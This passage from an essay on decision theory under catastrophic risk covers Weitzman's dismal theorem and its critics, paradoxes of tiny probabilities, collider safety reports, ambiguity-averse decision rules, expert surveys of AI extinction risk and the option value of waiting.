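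Weitzman's evidence comes from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He averages their results and puts the chance of more than 7°C at about 5%. When he adds the greenhouse gases that thawing soils might release, he gets a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these figures wildly uncertain. Later research narrowed the range, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 5°C. That range leaves out the slow releases that produce Weitzman's most extreme numbers.

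### Putting a floor under consumption

Weitzman doesn't believe that people should pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he assumes a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die, and sets the utility of death at zero. He derives D from λ, a figure like the value of a statistical life:

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

This λ is the ratio Jones calls v. The table uses γ = 2 and three values of λ. The last column shows the share of consumption people would pay to remove a 0.5% chance of extinction.

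| λ | Minimum consumption (today = 1) | Value of an extra unit at the minimum | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Jones) | 0.14 | 49 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 million | 83% |

The first two rows differ partly because they use different units. Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption, so the 3% is a payment for every year of life. The figure of 100 is the value of a whole remaining life relative to one year's consumption, so the 33% is a payment for a single year. The 1,000 is Weitzman's illustration of what civilisation might be worth beyond the lives of its present members, a value nobody has measured.

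The result of a cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend more on λ than on the discount rate, over which Stern and Nordhaus disagreed. For the same reason, a computer simulation has to include outcomes in which people lose 99% or more of their consumption. Weitzman says that no climate model of the time did so.

### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only under special assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, they should pay that amount even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, which no real society would do.

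The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough for the given γ. Nordhaus tested this by looking at large ten-year declines in the output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The chance of a decline fell roughly with the fourth power of its severity, or with the power 2.4 for the worst cases. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would need a γ of at least 4, which is higher than most estimates.

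That conclusion is too reassuring. The exponent he estimates describes the chance of a decline at least as bad as a given one, and in that case the theorem applies once γ reaches the exponent. For the worst declines, γ must therefore reach about 2.4, with a margin of error of 0.75, so a γ of 2 could be enough. National slumps are also weak evidence about a global collapse, since a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

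Nordhaus also argues that averaging the extreme results of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty in temperature estimates, because combining their data would give a narrower range. He derives an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had answered an earlier version of these objections. Weitzman thought most climate scientists would treat the studies as rival models, which can't simply be pooled, and he found even a 2% chance of more than 6.4°C disturbing.

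Weitzman's main reply is that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by capping the losses or cutting off the tail, but the answer is still sensitive to extreme cases because it depends on where the cap or cut is. For example, suppose two damage formulas in climate models both put the loss from 2.5°C of warming at 2% of consumption, but one divides consumption by 1 + aT² and the other multiplies it by e^(−aT²), where T is the warming in °C. At 10°C they give losses of 25% and 28%, and at 20°C they give 57% and 73%. No data can settle which is right, and both may be far too optimistic about a planet 20°C warmer. Weitzman (2011) later repeated that he cared much more about this basic point than about the mathematics he had used to express it.

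### What remains if extinction is a finite loss

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, separates the criticisms that succeed from those that don't. Several economists had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean that people should save everything. Once future people are certain to have something, a further unit is no longer infinitely valuable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that future people will have nothing except what is saved today, that they will otherwise live as people do now, and that anything saved is sure to reach them. With γ at 2 and no discounting, the best amount to save is only about 0.6% of consumption. If the chance is 1%, the best amount is 13%.

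Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can guarantee consumption to people in a ruined climate. If cutting emissions only makes the worst outcomes less likely, the expected loss can again be infinite. In one version of his model, the probability of extreme warming falls with the square of the temperature and damages rise with the square. Expected utility is then minus infinity whenever γ is above 1.5. If that is true under every policy, expected utility can't be used to rank the policies. Weitzman himself asks how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of nuclear power and of engineering the climate. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for a precaution unless that precaution has a thinner tail than the danger.

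The criticism Millner finds convincing concerns utility near zero consumption, and he recommends utility functions with a lower limit. He adds that Weitzman's formula mishandles population. It averages utility over whoever is alive, so it represents a catastrophe as a world of starving people, when a catastrophe might instead leave hardly anyone alive. Millner prefers to multiply population by the amount by which average utility exceeds a critical level, at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. With γ at 2, total losses then stay finite as long as population shrinks at least in proportion to consumption.

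If extinction is a finite loss, the theorem no longer gives an infinite expected loss, and there is again a cutoff below which the risk is worth taking. In the first example, valuing ruin at minus one million instead of 0 would lower that cutoff from 20% to about 1 in 40,000. Weitzman's point about ignorance still holds, because past data can't show whether the real risk is above or below the new cutoff. But the shape of the tail beyond extinction no longer matters, because no outcome there can increase the loss.

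### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Unlimited gains cause the same problem as unlimited losses. Without a minimum level of consumption, the economists' utility function has an upper limit but no lower one if γ is above 1, so it leads to extreme caution about ruin. If γ is below 1, the function has a lower limit but no upper one, so it leads to extreme risk-taking for very large gains.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty extends well beyond expected utility. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then offers further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

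| Number of swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Any rule for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

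- A reckless rule gives up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- A timid rule sometimes refuses to accept a tiny drop in probability in return for any increase in the prize, however large.
- An intransitive rule can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

A rule that isn't timid ranks each ticket above the one before it in a chain of swaps that takes the probability from certainty down to any level above zero. If the rule is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which is reckless.

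Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's theory has the same problem, since with r(p) = p² each swap still multiplies the ticket's value by almost ten. For a dangerous technology, a reckless rule permits any risk short of certain catastrophe if the possible gain is large enough. If success could be worth a trillion times as much as the present, maximizing expected utility would mean accepting a 99.9999999% chance of extinction.

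Timidity also has drawbacks. Suppose that, under a timid rule, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas start with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and change it in steps. Each step saves one person fewer in the same 1% of winning cases and multiplies the number saved by ten in the other 99%. Every step looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody, yet the timid rule does not rank it above the original.

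If timidity comes from an upper limit on value, choices can also depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Helping hundreds of millions of poor people would count for almost nothing if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. This objection is hard to answer for a rule that adds up all the good in the universe, but it has less force against a limit on how much one person can gain from living longer or consuming more, such as Jones's ceiling on the utility of consumption.

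The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) that people can do without decision theory when it leads to absurd results, as they did for most of history. This is sensible advice about the devil's tickets, where almost everyone agrees on what is absurd, but it helps less with extinction, because people disagree about whether a large sacrifice for a small reduction in risk is absurd or wise.

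### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to ignore any outcome that is unlikely enough. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up poor and close to death for no good reason, so very small probabilities should count as zero whatever is at stake.

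The choice of threshold can determine whether a catastrophic risk counts at all. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, while Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth would be ignored under Buffon's threshold but count in full under Monton's.

Whether an outcome falls below the threshold also depends on how finely one describes it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any threshold, but each exact way those years could go is extremely improbable. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem, but it means disregarding the worst outcomes however terrible they are. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who treats a possibility as having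 zero probability will refuse every bet on it, however good the odds.

Small risks also add up. If a million laboratories each run an experiment with a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, and each ignores any risk below one in a million, the chance of at least one disaster is 39%. A regulator could solve this by applying the threshold to all the experiments together, but then somebody has to decide which risks to group together.

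The philosopher Petra Kosonen, whose introductory essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* covers both this proposal and limits on utility, has raised a further problem. People who ignore small probabilities can end up giving something up for no benefit. Suppose Carla ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000. There is a 5% chance that she will soon be able to choose between saving 100 lives for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a million. If she gets that choice, she will gamble, because gambling saves 10,000 lives on average. Today, though, the chance that she will get the choice and win the gamble is only 1 in 2,000, so she ignores it. She would therefore commit to the safe option now even if that meant saving 99 lives instead of 100, although she could save all 100 by choosing the safe option later. Carla could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but she would then have to act against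 her preference when the time came.

These objections make a fixed threshold hard to defend as a principle of rational choice. It may still work as a rule of thumb for saving attention, provided people drop it when the stakes are very high or the small risks are numerous. But it is irrelevant to much of the debate about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people assign to disaster from AI are far from tiny, and Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is above every proposed threshold.

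### When the safety argument may be wrong

All of this assumes that the small probability is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be mistaken, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical error. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

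P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such report in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, about 1,000 times the stated risk. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would therefore barely change the total.

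A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the biomedical papers published between 1950 and 2004, and they surely missed many errors. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and the formula doesn't provide it. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and someone who thought the disaster wildly implausible before reading the report will still think so after finding a mistake in it. If that person puts the chance at one in a billion whether or not the argument is sound, the total stays at one in a billion.

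### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air, which could then spread around the world. Hans Bethe examined the idea and judged it practically impossible. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller calculated that burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

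The best-known figure for this risk is three in a million. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations gave a slightly lower figure. Bethe later rejected the story, saying that the physics had shown ignition to be impossible and that nobody had calculated a probability.

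If Buck reported Compton correctly, three in a million was mainly the risk Compton was willing to tolerate. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. No known calculation supports it as an estimate of the actual risk. Bethe's answer that ignition was impossible doesn't reduce the risk to zero, because it rules out ignition only if the argument behind it is sound. If that argument had a 0.3% chance of a serious flaw, and ignition had a 1 in 1,000 chance given such a flaw, the risk would also be three in a million.

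American weapons scientists seriously underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test in 1954, nine years after Trinity. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The error has little bearing on nitrogen, but it shows that excellent physicists could be wrong about which reactions mattered.

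### Collider safety reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, its laboratory asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to examine the disasters it might cause. They gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form, and added that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In a separate paper, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used astronomical evidence to argue that the risk was below 1 in 50 million.

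The physicist Adrian Kent replied that such limits are much less reassuring than they sound. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit that Busza and his colleagues derived from cosmic rays allowed 60,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected losses are $1.2 billion and $600 billion respectively. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation hazards, the risk could be no more than about 10^(−15) a year, even without counting future generations.

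His argument is strong against anyone who relies only on the astronomical limits. But those limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and Busza and his colleagues relied mainly on their theoretical argument. Judging whether the collider was safe enough therefore depended on how far people trusted that theory, which is the same difficulty Ord and colleagues describe.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for this disaster, though Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major safety study, put it below 10^(−40) in a talk. No argument is reliable enough to justify an overall risk that low. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw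 were also one in a million, the total would be 10^(−12), which is 10²⁸ times Mangano's upper limit.

The safety study was better than the number. Most physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once, but Mangano and Steven Giddings also considered what would happen if they didn't. Black holes made by cosmic rays might pass through the Earth, while slower ones from a collider could stay inside it, so the Earth's survival is only weak evidence that a collider is safe. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones and have survived for very long periods. Astronomers would also be alive to notice if such stars had vanished, whereas nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had.

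A second argument like this lowers the estimated risk far more than adding decimal places to the first. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. In the earlier example, the risk contributed by error would fall from one in a million to one in a billion. But independence is hard to achieve because physicists share the same training and many theories.

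## Deciding when the probability is unknown

To allow for a mistake in a safety report, someone has to estimate its probability, and the estimate is usually a guess. Expected utility theory treats a guess like any other probability. Many people don't want to stake much on a guess, and decision theorists have designed other rules for them. People who follow different rules can make opposite decisions even if they agree about how good or bad every outcome would be.

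### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right colour.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
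| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. If they are maximising expected utility, the first preference means that they think red is more likely than black. The second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

so they must also think black is more likely than red. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions, however much or little the player values $100. In Allais's test the probabilities are known and no utilities fit the usual choices. Here it is the probabilities that can't fit.

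The choices also violate a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage had made central to expected utility theory. Bets III and IV are the same as I and II, except that both also pay $100 on yellow. According to this principle, adding the same payoff to both bets should not reverse anyone's preference. But when Ellsberg tried his examples on other decision theorists, several, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking them over.

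Ellsberg reported conversations rather than an experiment, but later researchers found the same preference for known odds among students, managers and actuaries. The preference has exceptions. In 1988 Kahn and Sarin found that people disliked vague odds when they had a small chance of a loss, but tended to like them when they had a small chance of escaping one.

Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for information that is too scanty, unreliable or contradictory to support a confident estimate. He suggested that people in this position look at two numbers: the expected utility on their best estimate, and the lowest expected utility on any estimate they consider reasonable. They then value a bet at

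ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst reasonable estimate)

where ρ is their confidence in the best estimate. (This ρ has nothing to do with pure time preference.) If ρ is 1/4 and winning is worth 6, the four bets are worth 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which gives the usual choices. As people learn more about the urn, ρ rises towards 1 and they behave more like expected utility maximisers.

Ellsberg noticed that his rule favours the status quo, because people usually know more about what they already do than about an innovation. He warned that they may feel confident about the familiar course because they have overlooked some danger in it.

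### Rules for a range of probabilities

In the technology example, the present is worth 100, success 125 and ruin 0. If the evidence shows only that the chance of ruin is between 1% and 30%, the expected utility of going ahead could be anywhere from 123.75 (at 1%) to 87.5 (at 30%), and the 20% cutoff lies within that range of probabilities.

The simplest response is to pick one probability. At the midpoint of 15.5%, going ahead is worth about 105.6, so an expected utility maximiser accepts the gamble.

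Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, analyse a worst-case rule, which values each option by its lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the range. Under this rule, going ahead is worth 87.5, so the person refuses. The rule assumes the worst probability in the range, which is less extreme than assuming the worst outcome, certain ruin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from principles about preferences. Most are standard, but one allows for hedging. If two bets are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them must be at least as good as either. Someone who faces an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Under another principle, mixing two options with the same sure thing never changes which is better.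 Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who follows all the principles behaves as if they had a set of probabilities in mind and judged each option by the one that is worst for it, but the proof doesn't specify which set to use.

A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best cases. If w is the weight on the worst case, going ahead is worth

w × 87.5 + (1 − w) × 123.75

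which is above 100 as long as w is below about 0.66. Ellsberg's rule, with the midpoint as the best estimate, leads to acceptance if confidence in that estimate is at least 0.69.

People can also try to limit their regret, meaning how far their choice falls short of the best one available. Going ahead falls short by at most 12.5, when the risk is 30%, while holding back falls short by up to 23.75, when the risk is 1%. Someone trying to minimize the largest possible regret should therefore go ahead, while someone guarding against the worst case should hold back, though both could be called cautious.

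### The smooth model

The worst-case rule ignores everything people believe about which probabilities in the range are more plausible. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use those beliefs. Their model ranks each option f by

E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

To evaluate an option, a person first calculates its expected utility under each probability distribution π they consider relevant. They then apply the function φ to each result and average the transformed values using μ, the weights they give to the different distributions. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, bad results lower the average more than equally distant good results raise it, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

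Suppose someone gives equal weight to a 1% and a 30% chance of ruin. The table shows the guaranteed utility they would consider as good as going ahead.

| φ(x) | Value of going ahead | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x | 105.6 | Go ahead |
| −1/x | 102.5 | Go ahead |
| −1/x³ | 99.7 | Hold back |

With even more curvature, the value approaches the worst case of 87.5.

The model is attractive because it separates what people believe (μ) from how much they dislike not knowing the probabilities (φ). Larry Epstein challenged this separation in 2010 with new thought experiments about urns. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply by the model's developers, argues that the model handles them without difficulty.

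It is harder to say where μ should come from. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the model a foundation in principles of choice, and pays special attention to cases where a person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. This fits an urn that people can draw from repeatedly, but not a single chance of extinction, for which μ can only record somebody's opinion.

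### Robust decision-making in practice

Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision-making for problems where nobody trusts a single forecast. Analysts build a computer model and run each plan through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures. Algorithms then search the results for the conditions in which a plan fails. The analysts can revise the plan for those conditions and test it again. They look for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

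*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an application from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in a model of many different energy users who respond to prices and to one another. Some inputs were well known, such as the 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but for others they had only a range. There were far too many possible combinations of input values to test, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest.

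Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy's regret. The combination could beat a tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper at scale or people learned about them by using them. They also found that the combination was better when there was a moderate or large probability both that climate damage would be high and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and scale.

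An official could use this result without choosing an exact probability, because judging a probability "moderate or large" is much easier than putting it at 35%. The method's weakness is that all 1,611 futures come from one model. If the model leaves out an important process, running it more times won't reveal the omission, though the analysts invite participants to suggest new futures and plans.

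### Choosing what is good enough

Robust decision-making is mainly a way to explore a problem, but its developers also recommend a rule for choosing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this rule robust satisficing. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend a version of this rule. They argue that relying on a best guess is unwise, because a plan that is best on one estimate can be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't exclude. The worst-case rule instead gives too much weight to extreme estimates, since a single one can determine the choice.

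They compare the alternative decision rules to voting systems, with each probability estimate as a voter. Suppose a combined tax and subsidy is the best climate policy on 60% of the estimates and a tax alone is best on 40%. If each estimate counts only towards its best policy, the combination wins. But if someone splits the combination into two versions with different subsidies, each version may be best on 30%, and the tax wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Both versions can be good enough on the same 60% of estimates, so splitting the combination does no harm.

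This advantage depends on a fixed standard for what is good enough. RAND's researchers usually judge plans by regret instead, so adding a new plan can change which of the old ones pass. The difference is large enough to reverse the decision in the technology example:

| Standard | Share of the 1–30% range where going ahead passes | Share where holding back passes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at least 90 | 93% | 100% | Hold back |
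| At most 10 worse than the best option | 93% | 62% | Go ahead |
| Worth at least 110 | 38% | 0% | Go ahead |

For catastrophes in particular, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but measured by regret it would count as no loss. Their argument is convincing, but the last row shows how much the choice then depends on where the standard is set, since someone will gamble only if they consider the present unacceptable.

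The shares in the table also look like probabilities. Counting 93% of the range as more than 62% treats every part of the range as equally important, which resembles the precise judgement that people supposedly can't make under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence supports only a range, no single number in it is correct, so measuring part of the range doesn't measure the chance that the correct number is there. They admit that this reply fails when analysts count futures instead of estimates, because exactly one future will happen. They also accept that some other voting system might be better still, and that robust satisficing has no record of success over the long periods for which people recommend it.

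### Bayesian objections

A Bayesian gives every uncertain event a single probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Ellsberg imagined a Bayesian complaining that Ellsberg's rule counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. His cautious decision-maker answers that the best estimate rests on little evidence and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. The complaint is strong against anyone who believes the chance of ruin is 15.5%, because that person is as likely to die as someone who faces a 15.5% risk in a casino. The cautious decision-maker's answer works better for people who can't settle on a single number.

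Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, objected that the usual choices are inconsistent. Someone who prefers bet I to II and IV to III should prefer a coin toss between I and IV to a coin toss between II and III, yet both coin tosses give exactly a 50% chance of $100, whatever colour comes up. Gilboa and Schmeidler's hedging principle answers this objection. Bets II and III are each ambiguous, but one wins on red and the other on black, so a person can dislike both bets and still like a coin toss between them, because it removes the ambiguity.

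#### Refusing free information

The problem is harder when people learn something before they choose. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of ruin is exactly 15%. Going ahead is worth 106.25, and a planner who follows the worst-case rule accepts. Someone then offers a free test that is equally likely to come out red or green, but nobody knows whether the colour has anything to do with the danger. All the cases of ruin might follow a red result, which would make the risk 30% after red and zero after green. The reverse might also be true, or anything in between.

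Whichever colour they see, the planner thinks the risk could be anything from 0 to 30%, values going ahead at 87.5 and holds back, dropping a plan they approved of before the test. If they foresee this, they will refuse the test even though it is free, because they value going ahead without it at 106.25 and expect to end up with 100 if they take it. A Bayesian who sees no reason to link either colour with danger would ignore the result and go ahead.

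The planner could decide in advance to ignore the test, but this works only if they can stick to that decision when following the worst-case rule would mean changing it. In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the rule gives consistent choices over time if the set of probabilities has a suitable structure. To be consistent in this example, the planner would have to treat the risk as anything from 0 to 30% from the beginning, which would mean disregarding the one thing they know, that the risk is 15%.

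The problem is smaller for a planner who is already holding back. They will go ahead after a test only if the result brings the whole range of risks down to the cutoff or below, so by their own standard, seeing the result can't leave them worse off. A cautious government dealing with a new and poorly understood technology is usually in this position.

#### Which probabilities to admit

The worst-case rule is also very sensitive to the highest estimate in the range. If the highest reasonable estimate is 19%, going ahead is worth 101.25 and the planner accepts, but at 21% the planner refuses. Including one expert's estimate of 99% lowers the value to 1.25.

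The smooth model is less sensitive only if φ is not too curved. Suppose the 99% estimate gets a weight of 1% and the 1% and 30% estimates share the rest equally. With φ(x) = −1/x³, adding the 99% estimate lowers the value of going ahead from 99.7 to about 6, so an expert with 1% of the weight nearly has a veto. With ordinary averaging, the value falls only from 105.6 to 104.6, but people have to agree on the weights, and they don't agree on them for AI.

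### Experts who don't agree

Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. Surveys can only collect opinions, which vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event, who gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand.

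The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Growiec and Prettner cite a mean forecast of 5% for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026. AI accounts for about three of those five percentage points.

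People who work on AI safety are more worried. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set from 5% to 95%.

These surveys cover different events, which explains some of the gap. One of the 59 put extinction below 10% but thought a permanent loss of human control was much more likely, and added that such a future would not necessarily be bad. For that person, a value of 0 for every case of "ruin" would be too low.

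Lack of knowledge may also explain some of the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. But the people at the 2026 meeting know those ideas well, and their estimates still differ by a factor of 19.

Long discussion doesn't seem to produce agreement either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 forecasters with excellent records and 89 experts spent months on questions about catastrophe. According to Rose Hadshar, they deliberated in four stages. After excluding seven people who answered zero, a commenter on the 2026 survey calculated from the tournament's results that the middle 90% of estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

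The forecasters' reasons may explain why the gap persists. In the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a huge one. Nobody can check that until the smaller disasters happen, and by then it may be too late to act on the answer.

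The table applies the rules to two of these groups and to the original example, treating each estimate as a chance of ruin.

| Range of risk | Worst case | Midpoint | Mixed rule favours going ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10% (Forecasting Research Institute's medians for slow and rapid progress) | 112.5 | 117.5 | Always |
| 1–30% (original example) | 87.5 | 105.6 | Weight on worst case is below 0.66 |
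| 14–50% (middle half of safety leaders) | 62.5 | 85 | Weight on worst case is below 0.17 |

Even the most cautious rule favours going ahead under the first range, while under the last, going ahead requires either great optimism or a fixed standard for "good enough" that the present narrowly fails to meet. The choice of experts therefore matters more here than the choice of rule. The first range also understates the panel's disagreement, because it contains only medians.

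Neither group is neutral. The organisers of the 2026 meeting acknowledge that most participants had already decided that existential risk deserves their attention, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views. A broader panel avoids that bias but includes people who have thought less about the danger. A decision-maker has to judge whose estimates are reasonable before applying any of the rules, and someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the experts.

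## Waiting, learning and the risks of standing still

A decision-maker who doesn't trust the available estimates can delay the choice and look for better estimates. Waiting is most useful when one of the options is irreversible. A society that holds back a technology this year can still build it next year, but it can't choose again if it goes ahead and destroys itself.

### The value of keeping a choice open

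In the technology example, the present is worth 100, success 125 and ruin 0. Suppose the chance of ruin is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. The average risk is 22.5%, slightly above the 20% cutoff.

EU of going ahead now = 0.775 × 125 ≈ 96.9

EU of never going ahead = 100

EU of learning the truth first = ½ × (0.95 × 125) + ½ × 100 ≈ 109.4

A society that learns the true risk before deciding can go ahead if it is 5% and hold back if it is 40%. The extra 9.4 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. It doesn't yet account for any losses from delay.

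Option value can also be a reason to postpone a gamble that looks good. If the possible risks are 5% and 30%, the average is 17.5%, and going ahead now is worth 103.1, more than never going ahead. Learning the true risk before deciding is worth 109.4. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that this applies to irreversible decisions in general, such as building on a wilderness that nobody could restore. Even a planner with no aversion to risk should require more than a positive expected gain before taking a step that makes later information useless.

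Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. In the first example, a test that identifies the true risk 80% of the time raises the expected utility to 105. A test that is right less than 57% of the time has no value, because the risk would still be above 20% after a reassuring result.

Delay also does harm. Bostrom's timing model includes the people who die while they wait, and other disasters may happen in the meantime. Suppose each year of waiting removes 1% of the value of everything that follows. If the risk could be either 5% or 30%, waiting is better than going ahead at once only if people learn which it is within about six years. The case for waiting therefore depends on how quickly people learn, and on whether they can learn without using the technology.

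### Learning as time passes

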